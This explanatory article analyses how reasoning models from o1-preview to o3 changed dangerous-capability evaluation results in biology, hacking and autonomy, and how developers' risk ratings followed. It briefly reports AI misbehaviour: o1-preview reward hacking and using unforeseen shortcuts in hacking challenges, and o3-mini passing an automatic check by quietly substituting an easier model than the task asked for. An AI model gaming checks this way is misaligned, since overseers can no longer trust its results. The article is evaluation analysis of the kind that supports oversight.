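# How reasoning models changed dangerous capability findings, from o1-preview (September 2024) to late 2026

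## Reasoning models and dangerous capability tests

A reasoning model is a large language model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write a long series of useful intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek followed in January 2025.

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. They measure what a model can do, whether or not it would agree to do it. Developers run them before a release and publish the results in a document called a system card. In the year after o1-preview, the published scores and the official risk ratings both rose. It is harder to say how much of the rise came from the new training and how much from larger models, web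 access or changes in the tests.

### What reasoning training adds

A chat model such as GPT-4o starts as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The developer then turns it into an assistant in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it receives rewards based on which answers people prefer. OpenAI (2025) called these methods traditional when it used them for GPT-4.5, a larger chat model. A chat model can work step by step if the prompt asks for it, but this training does little to reward it for reaching a correct answer through a long derivation.

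Reasoning training takes its reward from problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI has published few details of its own method. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) the company wrote that o1 learns to correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones and to change approach when one fails. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the actual procedure for a comparable model. For each question the training program samples 16 answers and checks each against the known solution. It then scores every answer relative to its group:

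A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, ignoring a separate reward for correct format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. When DeepSeek trained a base model this way, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens.

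o1 was trained differently from earlier models and also spends more computation on each answer (test-time compute). OpenAI showed that its AIME accuracy rose smoothly with more training or more test-time compute. The headline comparison with GPT-4o combines both effects. With a single attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME, o1-preview 44.6% and the full o1 74.4%, but each attempt by an o1 model includes a long chain of thought.

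Some of OpenAI's other results help separate the effect of training from the effect of longer computation. When it sampled GPT-4o 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, the score rose by only about four points, to 13.4%. Most of o1-preview's lead therefore seems to depend on training that makes long computation useful, although voting is only one way to use extra computation and probably not the best one. DeepSeek's training run shows that more room to think can also be enough to raise scores. At step 8,200 the company doubled the permitted length of an answer, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the scores and the answer lengths jumped at that step, with the reward rule unchanged.

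The gains were also uneven across subjects, which matters for any inference from mathematics to weapons capability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 30 points in physics, 20 in chemistry, and 4 in biology (65.9% against 61.6%). The biology figure is weak evidence, because the consensus scores OpenAI published beside it are consistent with a set of only 19 questions. Still, these exam results gave no basis for inferring a large change in biological risk.

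### What the tests measure

Biology tests mostly consist of questions. OpenAI wrote those for GPT-4o with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. The questions covered the stages from the first idea through acquisition and production to release. A high score shows that a model supplies accurate information, but not whether a person could use that information in a laboratory.

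Hacking tests have mostly used capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the model must recover a hidden string from a deliberately vulnerable system. Tests of autonomous work give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as renting a server and loading another language model onto it.

Results come in a few standard forms. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. GPT-4o scored 95% pass@100 on OpenAI's coding interview for researchers. The score rises with k, so a model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a 22% chance in twelve. *Consensus@k* scores the most common of k answers. GPT-4o scored 69% consensus@10 on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Which measure matters more depends on the misuse. A hacker can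 see at once that an exploit has worked, so one success in many tries may be enough. A novice following laboratory advice usually can't tell good advice from bad, so the typical answer needs to be right.

A *pre-mitigation* model is a research version without the released product's safety training, which would hide some of the model's knowledge by making it refuse some questions. In the GPT-4o biology study, for example, one group of participants used a version that answered risky questions directly. *Uplift* is how much better people do with the model than with a baseline such as internet search. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study with biology experts and students, found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

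Pass@k is also central to a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after training with checkable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. On this reading, training makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally but gives it no new abilities.

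One objection is that enough attempts will produce right answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if the reasoning is also correct, and finds that training helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by manually checking the chains of thought for the hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 problems. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the evidence as "sharply divided", with some experiments showing trained models reaching solutions that the base model did not.

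The way these models are trained gives a reason to expect the limit. If all 16 sampled answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about standard training and proposes a curriculum of problems as the remedy. This doesn't settle the matter for o1, since Yue and colleagues worked with much smaller open models. But the dispute matters less for risk than it may seem. A capability that appears once in 128 tries is of little use to someone who cannot recognise the successful try. Greater reliability makes the model more dangerous in that person's hands, whether or not the base model could already succeed occasionally.

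### OpenAI's risk levels and Anthropic's tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used test results to rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It gave a separate rating for each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats.

For biology, low meant that a model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. Medium meant help that "increases ability for existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields" to create a known threat, for instance by supplying tacit knowledge or details of suppliers. A model reached high if it let an expert develop a novel threat, or if its help "enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat at all. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. Medium and high thus differed mainly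 in whether the model helped experts or novices. OpenAI reasoned that helping experts adds limited risk because they already have a great deal of knowledge and a reputation in their field.

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and other CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a novel one |
| Hacking | Makes operators markedly faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
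| Autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a toy project | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work on a production codebase |

Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or below. A model that scored high before safeguards could still be released if safeguards brought it down to medium, and OpenAI counted restricting access to trusted parties as a possible safeguard. OpenAI (2024) printed the rule at the top of its December system card for o1, and OpenAI (2025) restated it in a February update on its voluntary commitments. The April 2025 revision of the framework removed the medium level.

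The ratings warrant some caution. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative". A critical blog post on the GPT-4o card, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, complained that the high thresholds were alarmingly high and that the medium ones didn't matter at all. The complaint about the medium thresholds is close to right, since under the rule a move from low to medium blocked nothing. Such a move was useful as a warning of what might come next.

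Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a different scheme, AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels. In the first version, from September 2023, ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but gave information that was too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic placed its own models at this level. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomy. Later versions apply the labels to protective measures, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures. ASLs in these later versions thus describe the safeguards a capability requires, whereas OpenAI's levels grade the risk, and the levels of the two scales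 do not correspond one to one.

### GPT-4o in August 2024

OpenAI's last results before o1-preview are in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August. The company rated GPT-4o low for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy, but barely medium for persuasion, because its political texts did better than professional human writing in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall. The framework gave a model the highest rating it had in any category, so GPT-4o's overall rating was medium. Since OpenAI had already given a model that overall rating before o1-preview arrived a month later, the biology rating is the more useful one to compare.

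To test hacking, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often began sensibly and corrected errors in its code, but then it would stick with a failed strategy, miss the one insight the task required, or print files so large that they filled its context window. Several of these are failures of planning and backtracking, which reasoning training might be expected to improve.

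GPT-4o completed none of 100 trials of autonomous tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, though it managed individual steps such as logging into a machine. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for autonomous capabilities, ran a simple GPT-4o agent on 86 longer tasks and found no significant increase in capability over GPT-4.

### Three things that look like a step change

A step change here means a one-off jump in results above the earlier trend. Two other developments can look the same in the results.

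A sudden rise in test scores could be a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Suppose scores on a test had been rising by 10 points a year. A one-off jump of 10 extra points, followed by the old pace, gives total gains of 20, 30 and 40 points after one, two and three years. Doubling the pace gives 20, 40 and 60. The totals are identical after the first year, so only later models can show which happened. After a one-off jump, forecasters can keep using their old forecasts by raising them by a fixed amount, but if the trend is faster, those forecasts become less accurate every year.

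The other is a change in how developers test. OpenAI (2024) allowed o1-preview twelve attempts at each hacking task and 60 rounds of tool use, up from ten and 30 for GPT-4o. The task set also changed, from 172 challenges in four categories to "over a hundred" in five. OpenAI's chart for o1-preview includes GPT-4o at twelve attempts, but comparing the percentages in GPT-4o's August card with those in o1-preview's September card mixes differences between the models with differences between the tests. Ratings can also mislead, since a small rise in scores may move a model over a threshold and change its label from low to medium. Telling these cases apart requires testing older and newer models on the same tasks, with the same attempts and tools, and including enough models from before and after September 2024 to show a trend.

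## September 2024: o1-preview is rated medium for biology

Five weeks after GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI published one for o1-preview and o1-mini, a faster sibling model. The Safety Advisory Group, the company's internal panel for risk ratings, raised the CBRN rating from low to medium. It kept persuasion at medium, and hacking and autonomy at low. METR's separate tests of autonomous work found no advance over the best public model. OpenAI focused its CBRN tests on biology because it considered the barriers to entry lowest there.

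o1-preview scored far higher than GPT-4o on some biology tests but no higher on others. This variation doesn't appear in the ratings, which on their own suggest that biology is where reasoning training had an effect.

### Uneven gains in biology

The table compares GPT-4o with the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats an expert's answer on accuracy | 51.5% | 72.4% | 20.9 |
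| Beats an expert's answer on ease of execution | 54.1% | 74.3% | 20.2 |
| Beats an expert's answer on ease of understanding | 61.2% | 69.5% | 8.3 |
| ProtocolQA (troubleshooting) | 57.4% | 74.5% | 17.1 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | 2.4 |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% | 0 |

The top three rows come from one exercise, in which 44 biology experts made 5,575 comparisons across the models. For each comparison, an expert read a model's answer and a person's answer to a long question about laboratory work and picked the better one. OpenAI drew the human answers from the three best that experts with internet access had written for the GPT-4o study. GPT-4o's 51.5% on accuracy means it was already about level with a good expert with internet access, and o1-preview was clearly ahead.

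The result is weaker evidence than 5,575 comparisons might suggest, because the same few human answers were reused many times. The judges rated ease of execution by reading the answers, and nobody carried out the procedures. o1-mini scored 79.6% on that measure, higher than o1-preview, but only tied with the experts on ease of understanding, which is odd if both ratings reflect the quality of the advice. Outside testers also told OpenAI that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers had more detail. OpenAI reformatted the human answers to even out differences in style, but reformatting can't add detail, so some of the judges' preference may have been for detail itself.

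OpenAI also scored the models' own answers to long questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon. o1-preview did well on the four practical stages, often much better than GPT-4o, and poorly on the first stage, ideation. The pre-mitigation version of o1-preview graded the answers. OpenAI checked its grades against a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the marking scheme, but a model's grades of its own work are weak evidence, and the expert comparisons deserve more weight.

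ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tests from FutureHouse. Each question presents a common laboratory protocol with an error, describes the bad result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI used 108 of these questions in multiple-choice form and reported consensus@32 scores. On a test of this size, chance could produce a difference of about six points between two models, so the 17-point gain is probably real.

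The version of o1-preview that OpenAI released scored 81% on ProtocolQA, but most of the published scores come from a near-final version, which scored 73.1%. The final work on the model thus added about 8 points, about half the gap between the near-final version and GPT-4o. This put the released version ahead of the pre-mitigation model, which was supposed to represent the worst case. OpenAI gave no final scores for the tacit knowledge and cloning tests.

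The tacit knowledge questions, which Gryphon Scientific helped to write, ask for things that only people who work in the field or have tried the protocol would know. OpenAI described o1-preview and o1-mini as "non-trivially outperforming GPT-4o" on them. That is hard to accept, because the near-final version with safety training scored 66.7%, the same as GPT-4o, and the pre-mitigation version scored only 2.4 points higher. OpenAI had reported a consensus@10 score of 69% for GPT-4o in August, so retesting the same model under slightly different conditions changed its score by about as much as the supposed gain from reasoning training.

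Cloning Scenarios, also from LAB-Bench, consists of questions about multi-step plans for copying and joining pieces of DNA. OpenAI used only 33 questions, so 39.4% means 13 right answers. The margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of ten points. "Flat" here means that the test detected no gain, which doesn't show that there was none.

The pattern may arise because reasoning helps when the question contains most of what the model needs, but not when the answer depends on an obscure fact. A model can work out what went wrong from a faulty protocol and its result, but it can't deduce a laboratory trick that was absent from its training data. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, o1-preview scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o (42% against 38%), which fits this explanation. The cloning result fits less well, since those questions require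 long derivations. Outside scientists who examined o1-preview for OpenAI found that it could not design DNA constructs without external tools and failed at basics such as keeping track of positions in a sequence. If that explains the cloning result, the obstacle might not last, because ordinary software handles such tasks well.

OpenAI also gave the models a computer and tested them on a laboratory assistant's tasks, with ten runs per task. The safety-trained o1-preview fetched a genome file from a public archive in all ten runs, while the pre-mitigation version never did. Using a browser, o1-preview ordered DNA in only 10% of runs, while o1-mini and the older chat model GPT-4 Turbo succeeded every time. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate such work and ranked GPT-4 Turbo as the most capable. The test probably measured how well each model worked with the software more than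 its knowledge of biology, since results ranged from 0% to 100% among closely related models.

### Hacking stays low

On the capture-the-flag challenges, the final o1-preview solved 43.0% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 7.3% of the professional ones. The near-final version had solved 26.7%, 0% and 2.5%. OpenAI does not use the high-school tasks to set risk levels, so the low rating depended on the other two figures. The professional score slightly overstates the models' ability, because most of the solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. OpenAI also observed that stronger reasoning contributed to more reward hacking, in which a model reaches its goal by an easier route than the designers intended.

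The low rating for hacking was plausible, but the test didn't match the threshold. OpenAI had defined medium risk in terms of speeding up human operators, but it tested what the model could solve alone. A model that fails every collegiate challenge by itself might still save a professional a good deal of time, and OpenAI reported no trial with professionals.

The hacking scores also depended heavily on how OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published in December with the finished o1, gave o1-preview new scores of 50%, 25% and 16% under an updated method. It described these as differing "slightly" from September's, although the collegiate score had risen from 0% to 25% without any new training. That rise is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on any of the biology tests, which is a reason to distrust comparisons of hacking scores across system cards. OpenAI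 kept the hacking rating at low.

### OpenAI's case for medium

OpenAI rated o1-preview medium for biology because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which was how the company defined medium. It again considered the added risk limited, but thought the capability might be an early sign of future developments. The rating also reflected OpenAI's judgment that the model did not enable non-experts to create a threat, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

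The expert comparisons support the positive half, and so does a smaller study. Six biology experts spent a week answering the long questions by conversing with the pre-mitigation o1-preview. OpenAI reported that all six found it significantly useful on top of the internet and said it sped up their searches. Two said it gave them information they wouldn't have found online. They also encountered invented citations and mistakes in the details of very long protocols, and some preferred the internet for narrow questions. The evidence is thin because it consists of six people's opinions and OpenAI described no matching week with GPT-4o, but it does address the right question, which is whether experts do better with the model than with existing resources.

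It is less clear how much had changed since GPT-4o, which had already matched experts with internet access. OpenAI did not specify the score at which a rating changes from low to medium. The panel thought that threshold had been crossed somewhere between GPT-4o's 51.5% win rate and o1-preview's 72.4%, but the medium rating doesn't show how far past it o1-preview was.

The negative half had practical consequences, because only a high rating would have held up the release. OpenAI needed it to mean that o1-preview's advice was not good enough to get a beginner through the laboratory work, which is an empirical claim. It could also be read as a point about text in general, that someone still has to do the laboratory work however good the written advice is. On that reading, no chatbot could ever be rated high for helping novices, yet the framework's definition of high makes sense only if good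 enough advice can get a beginner through the practical work.

OpenAI was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test it directly, and in the meantime used ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios as early indicators. In an appendix to the same card, however, outside scientists judged o1-preview significantly better than existing models at proposing laboratory protocols that were "plausible, thorough, and comprehensive enough for novices". A novice may be able to follow a protocol on paper without being able to carry it out, so this finding doesn't contradict the summary outright, but it hardly supports it. In the press, The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* dropped the qualification and gave OpenAI's explanation as being that non-experts can't use the models to create biological threats.

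### Do the tests rule out help for novices?

That autumn, Luca Righetti questioned whether OpenAI's tests showed that o1-preview could not help novices, in a forum post titled *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded LAB-Bench, but wrote in a personal capacity. He credited OpenAI with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its claims, which other companies did not do. But he argued that a test can show a model is unable to help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. He found that none of the three multiple-choice tests met both conditions.

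The final o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, where FutureHouse's human experts had scored about 79% with internet search, though the test is plausibly easier than real laboratory coaching. OpenAI did not report the human figure. It also gave no human score for the tacit knowledge test, so readers could not tell whether o1-preview's 69% was a failing score or as good as an expert's. o1-preview fell short on Cloning Scenarios, where experts scored about 60% and guessing would give 20%. But FutureHouse had designed those questions to test whether a model could help professional researchers. Each question took experts between ten minutes and an hour, using specialised DNA software that o1-preview did not have. A model could fail these questions and still help a beginner with simpler work.

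Righetti said he couldn't tell from the published tests whether o1-preview deserved a high rating, and he doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

In principle, OpenAI didn't need three failures. A novice has to get through every stage of a project, so one stage at which the model is clearly no help would be enough. Cloning Scenarios can't establish this, because the skill it tests isn't necessary in every case. Righetti's suggestion that better tools might have raised the cloning score also has weak support. He himself reported that when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software, it saw "no clear effect" on this test.

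Righetti's point about people working with a model is stronger. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o, by his reading of the charts, novices scored 20–30% on long biology questions with the internet alone and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. In the September card, GPT-4o alone scored near zero on such questions. As Righetti conceded, OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, and if so the comparison means little. But a person can ask follow-up questions, discard nonsense and break a problem into parts, so a model's score on its own may be a poor guide to what a person can achieve with it.

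OpenAI had already described a better test in the sample scorecard of its 2023 framework, which checked whether a model deserved a low CBRN rating by comparing undergraduates using a search engine with and without the model. Its early-warning study of GPT-4 recruited 100 people, only half of them for their doctorates in biology, and its GPT-4o study randomly assigned novices to use either the internet or the model. But for o1-preview, whose rating went up, OpenAI reported results only for experts. This gap weakens OpenAI's claim more than any of the multiple-choice scores do, because the claim was about novices. Later trials did test novices, with mixed results.

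Readers of the post raised other doubts. The creator of BioLP-bench, another test of protocol troubleshooting, worried that tests meant to measure the same skill gave different results. GPT-4o and an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were five points apart on ProtocolQA, at 53% and 48%, but GPT-4o scored more than twice as high on BioLP-bench, at 17% against 7.1%. Righetti replied that o1-preview came within two points of the human experts on both ProtocolQA (81% against 79%) and BioLP-bench (36% against 38%), so BioLP-bench might simply be twice as hard. That explains o1-preview's scores but doesn't fully explain those of the other two models. Still, a gap of ten points on one test and five on the other isn't alarming, especially since guessing can raise multiple-choice scores. The expert scores are a bigger problem for the comparison, because BioLP-bench's experts were graduate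 students, while LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, used PhD-level scientists.

Another reader thought that cloning was not very hard and that most of the troubleshooting was already on YouTube, though it was slow to find. If so, a model adds little beyond saving time. But OpenAI's definition of medium counted faster learning as a real effect, and all six experts in its study, who also had internet access, reported that benefit.

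### Expert scores arrive in December

The December card for o1 filled some of the gaps in the September card by reporting expert scores on the tacit knowledge questions. The median expert scored 57%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. OpenAI stressed that no model beat the consensus. However, every model beat the median expert, and GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI had rated low, had already done so in September with 66.7%. Either the multiple-choice options give too much away or the test measures something other than the skill that holds novices back, so in either case it doesn't help show that o1-preview's advice is inadequate.

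The same card has better evidence for OpenAI. The company turned the 108 ProtocolQA questions into short-answer ones, which it considered harder and more realistic, and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42% and the consensus score was 57%. o1-preview scored below both, and its lead over GPT-4o was about eight points, compared with 17 or more in the multiple-choice version. Much of the gain reported in September may therefore have come from eliminating wrong options. The o1 models improved somewhat more on two other open-ended troubleshooting tests, scoring 13 to 16 points above GPT-4o on BioLP-bench and at least 11 points above it on 50 questions drawn from experts' own careers. Together, the open-ended tests suggest a gain of around ten points from GPT-4o to the first reasoning models, which is substantial but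 less than the headline figures.

This makes OpenAI's view of novices more credible than it was in September, because o1-preview had now done worse than a typical expert on a realistic test, but it doesn't settle the matter. A novice has no expert to ask, so the relevant comparison is with what the novice could do alone. Advice worse than an expert's might still help a novice a great deal, or it might mislead them with confident errors they can't detect. OpenAI repeated its September conclusion about non-experts almost word for word and again rated the model medium. The rules required no action at that rating, but the company wrote that it had strengthened its safeguards because the biology and persuasion risks had recently risen to medium. These included removing sensitive material from the training data and new policies on refusals.

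The December biology evaluations no longer included Cloning Scenarios, the one test that o1-preview had plainly failed. Models have since exceeded the human score on that test, according to *LABBench2* (2026), though the test's creators had always attached caveats to the human score. For troubleshooting, OpenAI switched to material that was not available online. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes a set of 52 protocols that PhD scientists wrote from their own laboratory practice, with three questions on each. Using unpublished protocols removes one way of inflating a score, but the test is still a written one. The novice trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also involved no laboratory work.

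## Autonomous task results from o1-preview to o3

Autonomous tasks test whether a model can finish a job on its own by running commands, reading the output and trying another approach when something fails, which written tests don't measure. Reasoning models had no clear lead over the best chat models on these tasks until 2025.

### METR's test of o1-preview

To test autonomy, METR connects a model to an agent program, which runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. METR says it tested GPT-4o on 77 tasks in 30 families, while OpenAI reported 86 tasks. METR's tasks include software engineering, hacking, machine learning and research, and take people from a few minutes to several hours.

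METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini before their release in September 2024. Both did worse than already public models when run with METR's basic agent program. After METR adapted the program to the new models, o1-preview performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model that Anthropic had released in June. On a separate set of seven AI research tasks, o1-preview made progress on two. Based on these results, METR found no advance over the best public model, but added that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

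METR thought the scores understated o1-preview partly because the model's reasoning and planning looked strong when staff read its runs. A little work on the agent program had also produced a large gain, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had only about ten days with the models, while users would have months to find better ways of running them.

This is a good reason to doubt that these were the highest scores o1-preview could get, but it doesn't show how much higher they could have been. Most models improve when someone tailors the software to them, and a failure that looks fixable may not be.

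### Good reasoning with poor tool use

An agent program works in a loop. It sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of the steps so far. It then turns the model's reply into a command, runs it and adds the output to the next prompt. If the program can't read the command in a reply, it can't carry out the model's plan, even if the plan is good.

Training on self-contained questions, as in DeepSeek's procedure, gives a model practice at long derivations but not at writing commands in a required format or reacting to unexpected output from a computer. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics and still do poorly at autonomous tasks.

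Small faults also add up over a long task. If a task takes 50 tool calls and each call has a 2% chance of an error that ruins the run, a model with a perfect plan will finish only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 78% without any improvement in reasoning. Real agent programs let a model recover from some errors, so the effect is usually milder, but recovery uses steps.

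### The joint test of o1 by the US and UK institutes

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), government bodies that test AI models, examined a version of the full o1 before its release in December 2024. OpenAI mentioned these tests in its system card but left out the results, which the institutes published themselves.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) separately tested o1 and compared it with o1-preview, GPT-4o and the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first ran practice tasks to find faults in the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set, made further repairs and ran it again. The version of o1 they tested often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output, so they added simple ways for it to recover. They warned that a version better optimised for tools might score higher.

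The table gives the main results for agents. UK AISI published no GPT-4o scores for its general task set.

| Test | GPT-4o | Sonnet (June) | Sonnet (October) | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking tasks, one attempt | 21% | 26% | 30% | 26% | 35% |
| Cybench hacking tasks, ten attempts | 28% | 33% | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| Machine-learning engineering | 24% | 30% | 49% | 49% | 48% |
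| UK tasks under one hour | – | 46% | 58% | 60% | 55% |
| UK tasks of one hour or more | – | 18% | 22% | 7% | 12% |

o1's clearest lead was on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. It solved every challenge that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, while no other model solved it once. Cryptography challenges often turn on working out some mathematics, so it is plausible that reasoning training helped. o1 also went on solving challenges late in its allowance of 100 messages, after the other models had levelled off.

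UK AISI found no such lead on its own 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which were private. On the challenges suited to a technical person with little security knowledge, o1 solved 79% within ten attempts and the October Sonnet solved 90%. On the 13 challenges at the level of an apprentice with one to three years' experience, the October Sonnet solved 46%. The report gives o1's score on these as 46% in one place and 36% in another, but 46% is probably right because no whole number of tasks out of 13 rounds to 36%. UK AISI considered the differences between o1 and the best comparison models to be within the margin of error.

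The machine-learning row comes from nine tasks in which an agent had to improve a model's quality or speed. US AISI set the starting solution at 0% and the best human result, or the maximum possible score where there was none, at 100%. On this scale, o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4o. The October Sonnet scored as well as o1-preview, so the difference between the two OpenAI models can't simply be credited to reasoning training.

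The reasoning models did have an advantage in some of UK AISI's other tests. On the hardest level of GAIA, which tests AI assistants on questions that require web browsing, o1 scored 26%, o1-preview 21% and the October Sonnet 12%. On a task that required working out a hidden rule from a function's outputs, both reasoning models scored above 80% and both Sonnets just over 50%. The October Sonnet did better in software engineering, scoring 67% to o1's 50%. All the models did badly on machine-learning tasks, where o1 and the October Sonnet each scored 2%.

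o1's worst comparison was on a task with deliberately unreliable tools, where the agent had to notice a wrong output and give the right answer instead. It scored 24%, against 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the October Sonnet. Without that task family, o1's average on the short tasks would be 58%, about level with the other two. The results for longer tasks are weaker evidence, because they come from only four tasks in three families.

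In biology, only US AISI published its findings. It gave o1 five question sets from LAB-Bench, and o1 did worse than human experts on all but one, which involved reading tables in research papers. Access to DNA software helped o1 a lot with questions about sequences but only slightly with Cloning Scenarios. But when US AISI took the most common of 20 answers, o1 with the software matched the experts on Cloning Scenarios too, though that set is small. In September, o1-preview had fallen well short of the experts on it without the software.

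US AISI also removed the answer options from 200 of the sequence questions, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379. An agent with good software could avoid some of these errors, so they may not be a lasting limit.

### o3-mini's medium rating for autonomy

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, and rated it medium for autonomy, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI (2025) based the rating on o3-mini's competence at well-specified coding tasks.

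The main evidence was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. o3-mini solved 61% of the problems.

o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools for editing files and debugging over repeated rounds. With Agentless, the simpler program OpenAI used for its other models, the release version of o3-mini solved only 39%, less than o1's 48%. OpenAI reported no result for o1 with the better tools, so it is unclear how much of o3-mini's lead of 61% to 48% came from the model and how much from the tools. The new rating shows that a reasoning model could do this kind of work with suitable tools, but o1, which OpenAI had rated low, might have done the same with them.

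Scores for the same model also changed between system cards. In December, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 40.9% for o1 and 41.3% for o1-preview. In January, o1's score was seven points higher. OpenAI cautioned that the comparison scores came from the latest versions of its models, which may explain the increase.

o3-mini still did poorly on tests closer to AI research, which is why OpenAI did not rate it high. One test asked it to reproduce changes that OpenAI's own employees had made to the company's code, and it scored 0%. It kept calling a tool that did not exist, even though the prompts gave several examples of the right format and told it that its own was wrong. That zero is poor evidence about research ability, since a model that can't submit working commands fails however well it understands the problem.

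MLE-bench supports OpenAI's judgment more strongly. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. With ten attempts at each, o1-preview, which had a low autonomy rating, won at least a bronze medal in 37% of competitions. That was over ten percentage points more than o3-mini, which had a medium rating.

The tasks on acquiring resources had also changed little since GPT-4o. In one, the model had to set up a server running Mistral 7B, a small open language model. o3-mini sometimes passed the automatic check, but staff who read those runs found major parts missing. In several, o3-mini had substituted an easier model. OpenAI had described the same failure in the o1 models in December. o1-preview had the highest overall score on these tasks.

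o3-mini did well on short, self-contained work, solving 92% of OpenAI's coding interview problems at the first attempt. GPT-4o had needed a hundred attempts to reach a similar score. OpenAI pointed out that such problems take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

### METR's estimates for o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini. METR reported their results as time horizons, a measure it had introduced the month before. To calculate a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its first estimates were about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. These figures are how long the tasks take people, and the model may take much less time or much more.

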